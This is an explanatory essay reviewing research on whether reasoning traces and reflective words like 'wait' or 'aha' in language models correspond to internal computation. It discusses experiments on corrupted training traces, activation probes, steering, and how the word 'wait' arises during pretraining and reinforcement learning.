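In the position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues report that training on incorrect traces outperformed training on correct ones. This is true of both small models on CoTemp and, by less than a point, of one model on bAbI. Correct traces did better in the other four comparisons, including the one with the largest model. Bhambri and colleagues themselves describe the results as varied and conclude only that correct traces do not necessarily improve answers.

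The study is less informative about why traces help, because they often didn't help. Answers alone gave the best score in three of the seven rows. The large exception is Qwen on MARCO, where correct traces added 23 points and incorrect ones added 17. Incorrect traces gave most of the benefit, as we would expect if the critique is right, but correct traces still scored six points higher.

Bhambri and colleagues also ran a statistical test for a link between trace accuracy and answer accuracy. They found none and wrote that the hypothesis of independence "is correct", but failing to find a link doesn't prove there is none. They also ran the test only on the models trained on incorrect traces, which had been taught to separate the two.

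### Wrong digits and disordered steps

The traces in these studies follow rigid templates, unlike the long, meandering text that reasoning models produce. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary practice. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct maths solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Its average score on four sets of competition problems rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then repeated the training with damaged traces, and state in the paper's subtitle that "structure, not content, is what matters".

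Some kinds of damage to the traces lowered the score surprisingly little. The model scored 63.1% after training on the same number of traces that ended in wrong answers, and 63.0% when the researchers removed every sentence with a word such as "wait" or "but". It scored 64.2% with half the digits replaced at random and 62.0% with 70% replaced. When the researchers replaced all the digits, however, the score fell to 2.7%, far below the model's score before any fine-tuning.

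A little arithmetic helps to explain the collapse. Suppose a share *p* of the digits is replaced by random digits from 0 to 9. In any one place, the probabilities are then:

$$P(\text{right digit}) = (1-p) + \frac{p}{10}, \qquad P(\text{each wrong digit}) = \frac{p}{10}$$

At *p* = 0.7, the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%, so a model trained to predict the next token can learn that the right digit is the most likely one, especially if it could do arithmetic beforehand. At *p* = 1, all ten digits are equally likely, so training teaches the model to write numbers at random. If the final answers were scrambled too, that alone could explain a score near zero. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from noisy content, but it doesn't show that content is unimportant.

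Traces with wrong final answers raise a similar difficulty, since a long solution can go wrong at one point and be sound everywhere else. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning on traces from a more capable model, even ones that ended in wrong answers, could give better results than fine-tuning on solutions written by people. It suggests this is because the model-written text was closer to what the trained model would produce. Since the comparison changes both the correctness and the style of the examples, it shows that a familiar style can outweigh errors, but not that the errors were harmless.

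Li and colleagues next kept the individual steps intact but disrupted their sequence. They used another language model to divide each trace into steps, then shuffled some of them, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems. They did not change the worked solution after the trace. The table gives the average scores.

| Change to the steps | 33% of steps | 67% of steps | All steps |
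|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Shuffling all the steps in the training traces eliminated the benefit of fine-tuning, and replacing all of them made the model score 12 points lower than before training. Models trained on shuffled steps still wrote long traces full of words like "alternatively". Over 92% of their responses began with such a word, before there was anything to reconsider.

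Kambhampati and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models are robust to "semantic noise" in their traces. The results on digits fit that claim, but the results on order count against it. Shuffling leaves each step unchanged but destroys the connection between steps, which is also part of trace validity. What Li and colleagues call structure is therefore partly logical, and they describe it as logical consistency across steps.

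Replacing all the steps with steps from elsewhere is also this study's closest equivalent to the maze experiment with swapped traces, but here it seriously hurt performance. One reason may be that the replacement steps came from many different problems and didn't form a coherent whole, whereas a swapped A\* trace is a complete, orderly search. Li and colleagues did not try swapping entire traces. Until someone does so with a large model and ordinary mathematics, we can't assume the maze result carries over.

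### Dualformer's shortened traces

The position paper also counts *Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) as evidence for "performance improvement with wrong traces". The team at Meta built Dualformer as a successor to Searchformer and left out parts of the A\* traces during training, using four levels of cuts. The mildest removes all the "close" lines, the next removes the costs as well, the third also drops 30% of the "create" lines at random, and the most severe removes the whole trace. For the maze model, each time an example came up, it had a 45% chance of keeping the complete trace and a 5% chance of having none.

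Su and colleagues tested the method on mazes of 30 by 30 cells, drawing 64 answers per maze and checking whether at least one was a shortest path. Dualformer succeeded on 97.6% of mazes, compared with 93.3% for a model trained on complete traces, and its traces were 45% shorter. Dropping steps from worked solutions to maths problems also helped slightly. For example, removing a tenth of the steps raised Mistral-7B's score from 16.9% to 18.6%.

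Most of Dualformer's cuts follow the structure of the search, and what survives is still true of the maze. Kambhampati and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say that the cuts remove steps arbitrarily and so destroy "any trace semantics". In the small grid above, the mildest cut would leave a list of the cells that the search reached, with their correct costs. A strict validator would reject this list because it could no longer reconstruct the search, but the list would be incomplete rather than false, and a student could learn a good deal from it. Dualformer shows that a model can do without a complete record of A\*, so it belongs with studies of how much detail a trace needs and is not evidence about wrong traces.

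One result from Su and colleagues suggests that the traces were useful. When they made the same model skip its trace and answer at once, its success rate fell from 97.6% to 80.0%. This doesn't show which feature of the trace helped, since skipping it removes both the content and the extra tokens.

### From training to the model's own trace

These experiments show that better accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned to write valid traces, or that it needed valid ones to learn from. Better scores alone therefore don't justify the word "reasoning". But the experiments don't rule out that a model's own trace affects its answer, since a model trained on traces that contain the solution may still depend on them.

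The maze models may be an example. When the model trained on correct random-wall traces failed, its most common first error was a malformed line, which occurred in 31% of its responses, compared with 4% for the swapped model. A search of the actual maze is long and easy to get wrong, whereas a swapped model can write out any search without affecting its answer. If the correct-trace model took its path from its trace, errors in the trace would carry over to the path, and this could partly explain why it scored so much lower. Its low accuracy would then be a sign that the trace mattered. Valmeekam et al. do not test this possibility. In about six out of seven cases where this model's trace followed the rules of the search, its answer matched the trace, but this is weak evidence that the model used the trace, because one internal computation could produce both.

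Models trained with rewards on ordinary problems offer some similar evidence. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026; SFT is supervised fine-tuning) describes a trial run in which a model received very little training on example traces before reinforcement learning. The researchers sorted 601 traces that had ended in wrong answers by type of error and found that early mistakes typically carried through to the end, as one would expect if later steps build on earlier ones. However, this sample excludes any trace in which the model made an early mistake and still got the answer right.

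The most obvious objection to the maze and arithmetic studies is that they used small models. Valmeekam et al. chose small models partly because the training data of large ones is mostly secret. So far, the evidence from larger models is less favourable to the strong version of the critique. At 8 billion parameters, training on correct traces worked better than training on swapped ones for every kind of maze, and better than training on incorrect ones for CoTemp. At 32 billion, disordered steps eliminated the benefit of training.

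## Whether "aha" marks a change inside the model

The training experiments provide little evidence about what happens inside a model when it writes "aha". Kambhampati and colleagues make an argument that, if sound, would settle the question without any measurement. They accept that a person may say "aha" to report a sudden change of internal state, but consider that reading unwarranted for models, "which do not have any such internal state". They add that the next computation will differ from the one before "aha" only because the context contains one more token. They are largely right about the extra token, but whether models lack the relevant internal state depends on what counts as one.

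### What carries over from one token to the next

Suppose a model is working on the earlier question about the minutes between 14:50 and 17:20 and has just written "From 14:50 to 16:50 is two hours, so 110 minutes." It produces the next token as follows.

1. The model converts each token of the context (the question and its own text so far) into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers.
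2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small neural network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations.
3. For every token, each layer also computes a "key" and a "value". The key helps determine how much a later position draws on that token, and the value is what the later position receives. Software keeps the keys and values in a cache to avoid computing them again.
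4. The final vector at the last position, here the full stop, determines the probabilities for the next token.
5. If the software draws "Wait", the model processes only that token next and gets what it needs about earlier ones from the cache.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, write the second step as two equations:

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

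Here *h*ᵢ is the vector at position *i*, ℓ is the layer, and MLP is the small neural network. Attention uses the vectors at every position up to *i*.

The tokens so far determine the contents of the cache. If someone deleted the cache and ran the same model on the same text, the model would compute the same keys and values again, apart from rounding differences. The model therefore has nowhere to store a realization separately from the text.

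The new token also adds very little information. With a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, the most it can add is:

$$\log_2 129{,}000 \approx 17 \text{ bits}$$

Sampling a token usually adds little information. If the model gave "Wait" a probability of one in four, drawing it adds only two bits, because the context had already fixed the probabilities.

Attention in a given layer reads vectors from that same layer. If a result first appears in a layer near the top, later positions can therefore use it only in that layer and above. It can reach lower layers only through the token that the software samples.

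### What the argument leaves out

The activations can still represent an error. A chess player who has seen every move may take a while to notice that White can force checkmate, even though the moves already determine it. Similarly, the words "two hours, so 110 minutes" contain a mistake whether or not the model's activations represent it. The model computes new activations at each token, and those at the full stop may represent the mistake even if those a few tokens earlier did not. If representing the mistake raises the probability of "Wait", the word reflects a change inside the model.

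The critics also compare the wrong moments. People usually have the realization before they say "aha", so the computations leading up to the word matter more than the one after it.

Even one added token can have a large effect on what follows. In one method Zhu and colleagues tested, software adds "wait" when a model has produced a short response, and the model continues. With this method, a distilled version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters (a smaller model fine-tuned on R1's output) wrote an average of 10,122 tokens on a set of maths problems, compared with 4,755 normally. Some of the increase comes simply from making the model continue after it would have stopped. The word "wait" alone is also poor evidence of a change inside the model, because here the software added it without any such change.

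Kambhampati and colleagues may mean only that a model has no lasting state apart from its text. The architecture supports that claim, but the claim doesn't show that "aha" marks no change inside the model. They also ask for evidence that the tokens correspond to internal computations, which makes sense only if a model has such computations. Researchers can look for those by measuring activations.

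### Answers that appear in activations before the text

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured activations in a 671-billion-parameter version of R1 and in GPT-OSS, a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model. They used four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains harder, graduate-level science questions.

The researchers used three methods to try to determine the model's final answer at successive points in its trace. The first was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's activations which option it would eventually choose, whether or not that option was correct. The second was to cut the trace short and make the model answer immediately. The third was to give the trace so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ask whether the text indicated an answer yet.

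On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, well before Gemini could identify an answer in the text. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer more than 90% confidence before the trace began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

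On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast Gemini's did. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks were closer for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

A probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model, so the researchers also trained one on random labels. It reached 28.2% accuracy on MMLU-Redux, about chance level, compared with 88.0% for the original probe. A simpler probe that looked at one position at a time reached 31.9%. The successful probe combined activations from many positions, so information about the answer seems to be spread across the trace, where later computations can also access it through attention. The probe doesn't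 show that the model uses this information, but the forced answers show that the model could often give its final answer early.

These results rule out the literal claim that the model has no internal state for a trace to reflect. They also give critics one of their better examples, because a trace can still read like deliberation after the model's answer has stopped changing.

### Reconsideration and changes in confidence

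The same probes can show whether a model's apparent changes of mind coincide with changes in its expected answer. Gemini labelled three kinds of "inflection point" in the traces: reconsiderations such as "hmm", realizations such as "oh", and backtracking, where the text explicitly corrects an earlier step. Boppana and colleagues then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. On MMLU-Redux, these were 215 of 522 traces for R1 and 124 of 514 for GPT-OSS. The table gives inflection points per 1,000 steps, counting each paragraph of a trace as a step.

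| Inflection point | R1, always confident | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, always confident | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 15 | 33 | 43 | 68 |
| Realization | 4 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 20 | 45 | 53 | 96 |

Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but the table shows a weaker pattern. Confident traces had a little under half as many inflection points per step for R1, and a little over half as many for GPT-OSS. If the phrases were only decorative, we might expect equal rates, so these figures are some evidence that the wording is correlated with the model's uncertainty.

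But the difficulty of the questions could explain much of this. A hard question may both lower the probe's confidence and make the text resemble a person struggling, without either causing the other. The labels may also skew the result, because Gemini was instructed to flag only genuine changes of course. A "wait" that led nowhere might not count, which would make the remaining inflection points look more meaningful than reflective phrases in general.

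If "aha" marks a change inside the model, the two should also occur close together. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer and checked for inflection points within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump as in stretches without one. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, where the trace seemed to matter more. For GPT-OSS, they write that inflection points tended to come before jumps, but an appendix also reports that reconsiderations followed 59% of its jumps on MMLU-Redux, compared with 35% of other stretches. The results changed substantially with the jump size and number of steps used, and they concluded that there was no consistent pattern.

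A written realization can still coincide with a measurable change inside the model. One question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted the Python 2 answer, with its confidence rising to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a different answer. One example can't show how often this happens.

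The word "wait" can appear before or after such a change. *Oops, Wait* (2026) compares where the word appears with the point where the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, "wait" typically extends or reconsiders a line of thought, while after it the word often introduces a check or a restatement, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". Many uses of "wait" are therefore not signs of a discovered mistake.

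### Activity just before "wait"

Some researchers have looked for the origin of "aha" in the model's activations. An early attempt, *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), compared distilled R1 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On harder logic and arithmetic puzzles, the distilled models became more likely to start sentences with conversational words such as "wait" than with words such as "calculate". The researchers measured the output probabilities of words they had chosen because those words distinguished the two groups of models, so the result mainly describes a difference in style.

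Yang and colleagues also looked at whether activations separated puzzles by difficulty. In later layers, the groups became less distinct in the distilled models and more distinct in the ordinary ones, and the researchers inferred that "aha moments" change how a model perceives difficulty. But their measure of separation runs from −1 to 1, with values near zero meaning that groups overlap, and the reported scores all lie between −0.045 and about 0.010. The groups were therefore barely separate in any layer with a reported score. The researchers also compared difficulty levels rather than activations before and after an "aha".

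Zhu and colleagues took the activations of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model at the token just before "wait", which was often a full stop. They compared these with activations at the same kinds of token where no reflection followed within 100 tokens, which removes differences due simply to the token. In layer 15 of 28, the two groups formed visibly separate clusters on a two-dimensional plot. The pretrained model from which the distilled one was made showed the same separation when the researchers gave it the distilled model's text to continue.

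Some difference is inevitable, because the model computes the probability of "wait" from these activations. A separation in the middle layers indicates that something relevant to "wait" is computed well before the last layer, but not what it is. The model might be recognizing a mistake, following a habit of checking after an answer, or just preparing to output the word.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers took the model's average activation before "wait", subtracted its average activation without reflection, and used the resulting vector to alter the model as it ran. Strengthening this direction increased the average response on the maths problems from 4,755 to 9,458 tokens, and weakening it reduced the average to 3,716. Accuracy changed by only a few points. The vector therefore affects how the model writes, but a vector that only made the model less likely to stop could also lengthen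 its responses.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, broke the activations into smaller components. They trained a tool called a crosscoder to describe the activations of a distilled 8-billion-parameter model and its base model as combinations of 32,768 "features", each a direction that recurs in the activations. They then estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if they removed a feature *j*:

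$$m_j(x) = M(x) - M(x \mid f_j = 0)$$

*M*(*x*) is the total probability of the various spellings of "wait" after a text *x*, and *f*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j*. The researchers averaged the estimates over 620 texts and picked the 50 features that most promoted the word and the 50 that most suppressed it.

The researchers then added these features to the activations, or subtracted them, while the model looked for three primes that add up to 100. Many of the features that promoted "wait" soon made the model repeat "WaitWait", and the researchers' best guess is that these features just make the model more likely to write the word. Features that suppressed "wait" had more interesting effects. One sent the model back to its initial approach, and another made it write "I don't know" repeatedly.

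These features evidently influence more than a single word. However, the steering experiment used only one problem. At the strongest setting, the researchers added a vector one and a half times as long as the activation it altered, so the model may have behaved in ways it rarely would on its own. In a further test of four features on 100 maths problems, they steered only the first 100 tokens because steering the whole response made it worse.

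Troitskii and colleagues also cite a study more directly about errors, in which Zhang and colleagues used simple probes on a model's activations to predict with high accuracy whether its intermediate solutions were correct. Such information could lead a model to write "wait" after a mistake. To show that it does, researchers would still need to alter that information and see whether the model stops writing the word.

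### Words the model does not write

Probes look for something the researcher has chosen in advance, such as one of four answers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a more open-ended method at Anthropic. Their "Jacobian lens" estimates which words an activation tends to make a model write, either immediately or later. They measure how a small change in the activations of one layer affects the final layer, and average the effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

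$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here *t* is the position of the change and *t*′ is the same or a later position. Applying this average to an activation gives a ranked list of words. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the response.

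Some results resemble an unspoken "wait". When the researchers wrote the beginning of a reply that went against a Claude model's preferences, the lens showed "BUT". After the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, the lens showed "damn". Activations also reflected a bug in code the model was reading. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the activations picked out by the lens left the model fluent but impaired its more complex internal reasoning. A model can therefore have an objection or assessment in its activations without writing it down, and such activations can affect what it does.

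The lens is designed to describe everything in words. A reading of "damn" means that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write "damn", which need not involve anything like annoyance. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete, and note that its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

These findings also weaken an argument by Zhu and colleagues, who concluded that their reflection vector captured something deeper than the word "wait" because it was very different from the model's vector for that word. Gurnee and colleagues built their lens to correct for changes in how a model represents information from one layer to the next. Because of such changes, a middle layer could encode an upcoming "wait" in a form very different from the word's own vector.

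Gurnee and colleagues compare these activations to the brain's global workspace. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. They limit the comparison to function and take no position on whether models have experiences. The brain's workspace is thought to depend on signals that loop back, whereas the sharing they found happens within a single pass through the layers. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache responded with a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several exchanges with a member of the team. The team changed its report partly because of the neuroscientists' questions.

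For a good test of an "aha", researchers would first find activations that represent a particular mistake or new idea before the word appears. They would then remove those activations to see whether the "aha" disappears, and check whether the text that follows describes the same mistake or idea. R1-Zero's famous passage would be a poor candidate because the printed text identifies no mistake.

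## Reflective phrases in models before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek credited reinforcement learning for R1-Zero's tendency to reconsider its work. If reinforcement learning created this tendency, the base model should show little of it. Within weeks of DeepSeek's report, researchers began to test this by giving base models maths problems and searching the responses for reflective phrases.

### Counting "recheck" and "rethink"

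In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (February 2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues reported a pilot study of base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math families. They put each of 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, into a prompt template, either R1-Zero's or one from another project. They then drew eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures (settings that control how randomly the software picks tokens), which gave 40,000 responses per model.

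Liu and colleagues then looked for phrases that suggested self-reflection. They excluded "wait" because it may be unrelated to reflection. Qwen2.5 models wrote "rethink", "recheck" and "try again", and DeepSeek-Math wrote "let's think again", but Llama-3.1-8B wrote no such phrases. The phrases became more common at higher temperatures. One base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, corrected itself on a problem that another team had used to illustrate an "aha moment" after training.

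The pilot study didn't include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to make R1-Zero. In March, several of the same researchers tested it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They gave it 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template and combined two ways of detecting reflection. One was a list of 15 phrases, such as "double-check" and "reconsider". They again left out "wait", and this time also "try again", because both had produced too many false positives.

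The list still wrongly flagged some responses. In one, "increase *k* and check again" was an ordinary step in trying out numbers. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o-mini judge each response. It made different mistakes, such as treating a move from 496 to the next candidate, 492, as reflection, so each method helped filter out the other's errors. The researchers counted a question as showing self-reflection if at least one of its eight responses did.

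By this measure, nearly all the base models reflected, including DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero did so more often, but its correct responses had much more room for a reflective phrase, averaging 4,965 characters compared with the base model's 621. The choice of phrases and settings also affected the results. Llama-3.1-8B produced no reflective phrases in February, but the March paper reports that Llama models often wrote "think again".

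The paper's best-known evidence is a set of individual examples, which show that DeepSeek-V3-Base could write "aha" and "wait" but not how often it did. In one, while simplifying a sum of sines, the model writes "Aha!" and then tries to apply a formula for sin 3*a* to sin(*a* + 2*b*), which generally doesn't work. In another, while counting the numbers in the first rows of Pascal's triangle, it writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The stage direction suggests that the model was imitating some kind of informal dialogue, but the formula that follows is correct.

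### Wrong solutions followed by "Wait,"

Base models have finished pretraining, so these studies couldn't show when the behaviour first appears. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025), published in April, studied OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints, copies saved at different points in training. Researchers at the company Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints, with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters, on six sets of problems in maths, code, logic and general knowledge.

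The researchers supplied the reflective phrase themselves. They gave a checkpoint a question and a worked solution that reached the wrong answer, added "Wait," and let it continue. In some tests the solution contained errors they had introduced with another model's help, and in others it was the tested model's own failed attempt. One checkpoint, after 198 billion tokens of pretraining (about 5% of the usual amount for this model), continued with "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and gave a new answer.

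The researchers found reflection on introduced errors in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, and reflection on the model's own errors in 154 of 240. These figures are generous because any correct answer after a wrong solution counted as reflection, even if the text never mentioned a mistake. One such answer was enough for a combination to count, although the largest set had 9,070 problems. The paper also states that models showed some ability to correct themselves in about 64.2% of "task attempts", but that figure is 154 divided by 240, which is a share of combinations rather than attempts.

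A narrower and more informative measure counts only responses that explicitly acknowledge and address an error. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to identify these responses and compared its labels with human labels on three problem sets. When DeepSeek-V3 labelled a response as reflective, it was right 95% to 100% of the time, but it missed between a quarter and two fifths of the cases people found. Explicit reflection became more common as pretraining went on. For errors the researchers introduced, its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining compute ranged from 0.49 to 0.85. For the models' own errors, the range was similar (0.49 to 0.88), but accuracy improved less consistently, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.69. The models therefore became more likely to acknowledge their own mistakes without becoming equally reliable at correcting them.

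On one set of school arithmetic problems, the researchers also tried adding nothing, or adding "Wait, I made a mistake". Checkpoints corrected some errors even with nothing added. Accuracy after a plain "Wait," closely followed this formula:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{mistake}} + (1 - e) \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{none}}$$

Here *e* is the share of responses in which the model explicitly reflected after "Wait,". The next term is its accuracy when the added text announced a mistake, and the last is its accuracy when nothing was added and it did not explicitly reflect. For example, if *e* were 40% and the two accuracies were 50% and 10%, accuracy after "Wait," would be 26%. The researchers conclude that "Wait," raises accuracy by causing explicit reflection. However, models may have acknowledged mainly the errors that were easy to spot, and might have fixed many of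 them anyway.

### Where "wait" comes from

A model may be able to continue sensibly after "Wait," without being inclined to write the word. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied this inclination in *Inherited, Not Invented*, an October preprint, by tracing "wait" through the training histories of 120 released or final models. They counted every spelling of the word in responses to problems from MATH-500, a standard test set, and divided by the number of tokens to adjust for length. They treated fewer than 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens as near absence.

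The table gives some of their results. "Before" refers to the base model or the previous stage of training.

| Model and training | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, zero-RL | 10.8 | 91.4 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, zero-RL | 16.9 | 76.0 | under 0.01 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, zero-RL | 21.4 | 75.8 | 0 | under 0.01 |
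| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, zero-RL | 71.2 | 79.0 | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fine-tuning on traces | 35.8 | 89.5 | under 0.01 | 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1 | 35.7 | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL | 52.3 | 84.9 | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B, zero-RL | 65.8 | 76.4 | 4.95 | 6.62 |

Kou and colleagues examined 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models that almost never used the word "wait". These were Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, for example, used it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In the researchers' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, phrases such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not take its place. The researchers excluded runs whose accuracy in their tests was far from the published figure, a rule they added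 after seeing some early results. The rule makes little difference, since without it "wait" would have stayed nearly absent in 22 of 23 runs.

The accuracy gains from reinforcement learning are less impressive than they look, because base models can do very badly with an unfamiliar prompt. The base model of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 10.8% with that project's template but 50.4% with another. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 with no template and 0.0% with R1-Zero's template. Part of the gain in some runs therefore came from adapting to the prompt, and there is no reason to expect a model to need to write "wait" to do that.

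The one exception was General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself, as in "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The same training on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model left the rate at 0.04. Kou and colleagues suggest that the smaller model had learned the word in pretraining, which included extra reasoning material and synthetic text, but rarely wrote it before the later training.

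By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces picked up "wait", which their base models had lacked. The fourteenth, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, mostly began sentences with "but" or "perhaps" instead. Its rate for "wait" was about 0.2 per 1,000, below the 0.5 that the researchers required for these models but above the limit of 0.05 that they used for zero-RL runs. Using the 0.05 limit for both groups would have given 14 of 14.

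The clearest evidence of when "wait" appeared comes from OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2, because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. During pretraining, the model used "wait" at most about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, a further period of training on selected material, the rate was 4.03. That material included traces from reasoning models, which are the obvious source. But only the timing supports this explanation, since nobody repeated the training without the traces. The pretraining checkpoints also solved almost none of the problems, so there was little mathematical work in which "wait" might have appeared.

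Many of the new uses weren't reflective. Experts judged 2 of 27 sampled uses from pretraining to be reflective, and 15 of 27 from mid-training. If those samples were typical, reflective uses rose from about 0.003 to 2.2 per 1,000 tokens, an even steeper increase than in uses of the word overall.

Ordinary pretraining doesn't necessarily teach a model to use reflective phrases. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model wrote "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and the chat models made from it never used the word. Yet OLMo-2 models could correct errors when Essential AI's researchers supplied the word.

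### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited word

If a base model already uses "wait", reinforcement learning can make the word much more common. With the zero-RL method released by OLMo-3's developers, the rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900, then fell to 12.4 in the final model. The increase was smaller in MiMo-7B, whose base model also used the word.

The style also changed in OLMo-3. The share of uses written with a capital and a comma ("Wait,") fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, repetitions such as "Wait, wait" became more common, and sentences beginning with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. On one problem, the base model used "wait" 10 times, including in "Wait, is that correct?" The final model used it 36 times, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1," which restates a correct value without questioning anything.

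Rewarding correct answers doesn't always make a model use more reflective phrases. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own version of Group Relative Policy Optimization, without the penalty for drifting from a reference copy. After 400 steps, their model used "wait" 0.81 times as often as the base, while the model trained by OLMo-3's developers used it 1.58 times as often at that point. Growth in reflective phrases therefore depends on details of the training method and isn't a general sign that a model is learning to reason.

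In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences began with "Wait,". Reinforcement learning then reduced the rate of "Wait" from 7.52 per 1,000 tokens to zero, although the researchers had predicted it would increase. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and earned no reward, so training might have just removed long responses. But a repeat with a higher limit gave almost the same result.

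Kou and colleagues conclude that training penalised the word itself. Another possibility is that the model largely returned to its old style. When the traces began sentences with "Next," instead, reinforcement learning removed 88% of those uses too, though the word has no connection with reflection.

### "Wait" after planted errors

Kou and colleagues tested whether a model writes "wait" because something is wrong, which none of these counts shows. They prepared pairs of partial solutions, one correct and the other identical except for a single arithmetic error. They had a model continue both and recorded whether it wrote "wait" or a similar word within two sentences. They called this a hit after an error and a false alarm after a correct solution.

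They summarised the results with two measures that psychologists use to study perception:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

*H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the word distinguishes errors from correct work, and is 0 if the word is equally common after both. The criterion, *c*, measures the threshold for writing the word, so a lower value means that the model writes it more readily. A better sensor in a smoke alarm would raise *d*′, while setting the alarm to go off with less smoke would lower *c*.

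The table shows the results for "wait" alone in OLMo-3, before and after zero-RL.

| Model | After an error | After correct work | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Final | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The paired solutions differ only in the error, so the error must have made "wait" more likely. It already had this effect in the base model. Reinforcement learning made "wait" more sensitive to errors and more common in general. Kou and colleagues had expected the word to lose its connection with errors, much as words in human languages can lose their original meaning through frequent use. In the OLMo-3 models that developers had first fine-tuned on traces, reinforcement learning changed both measures much less.

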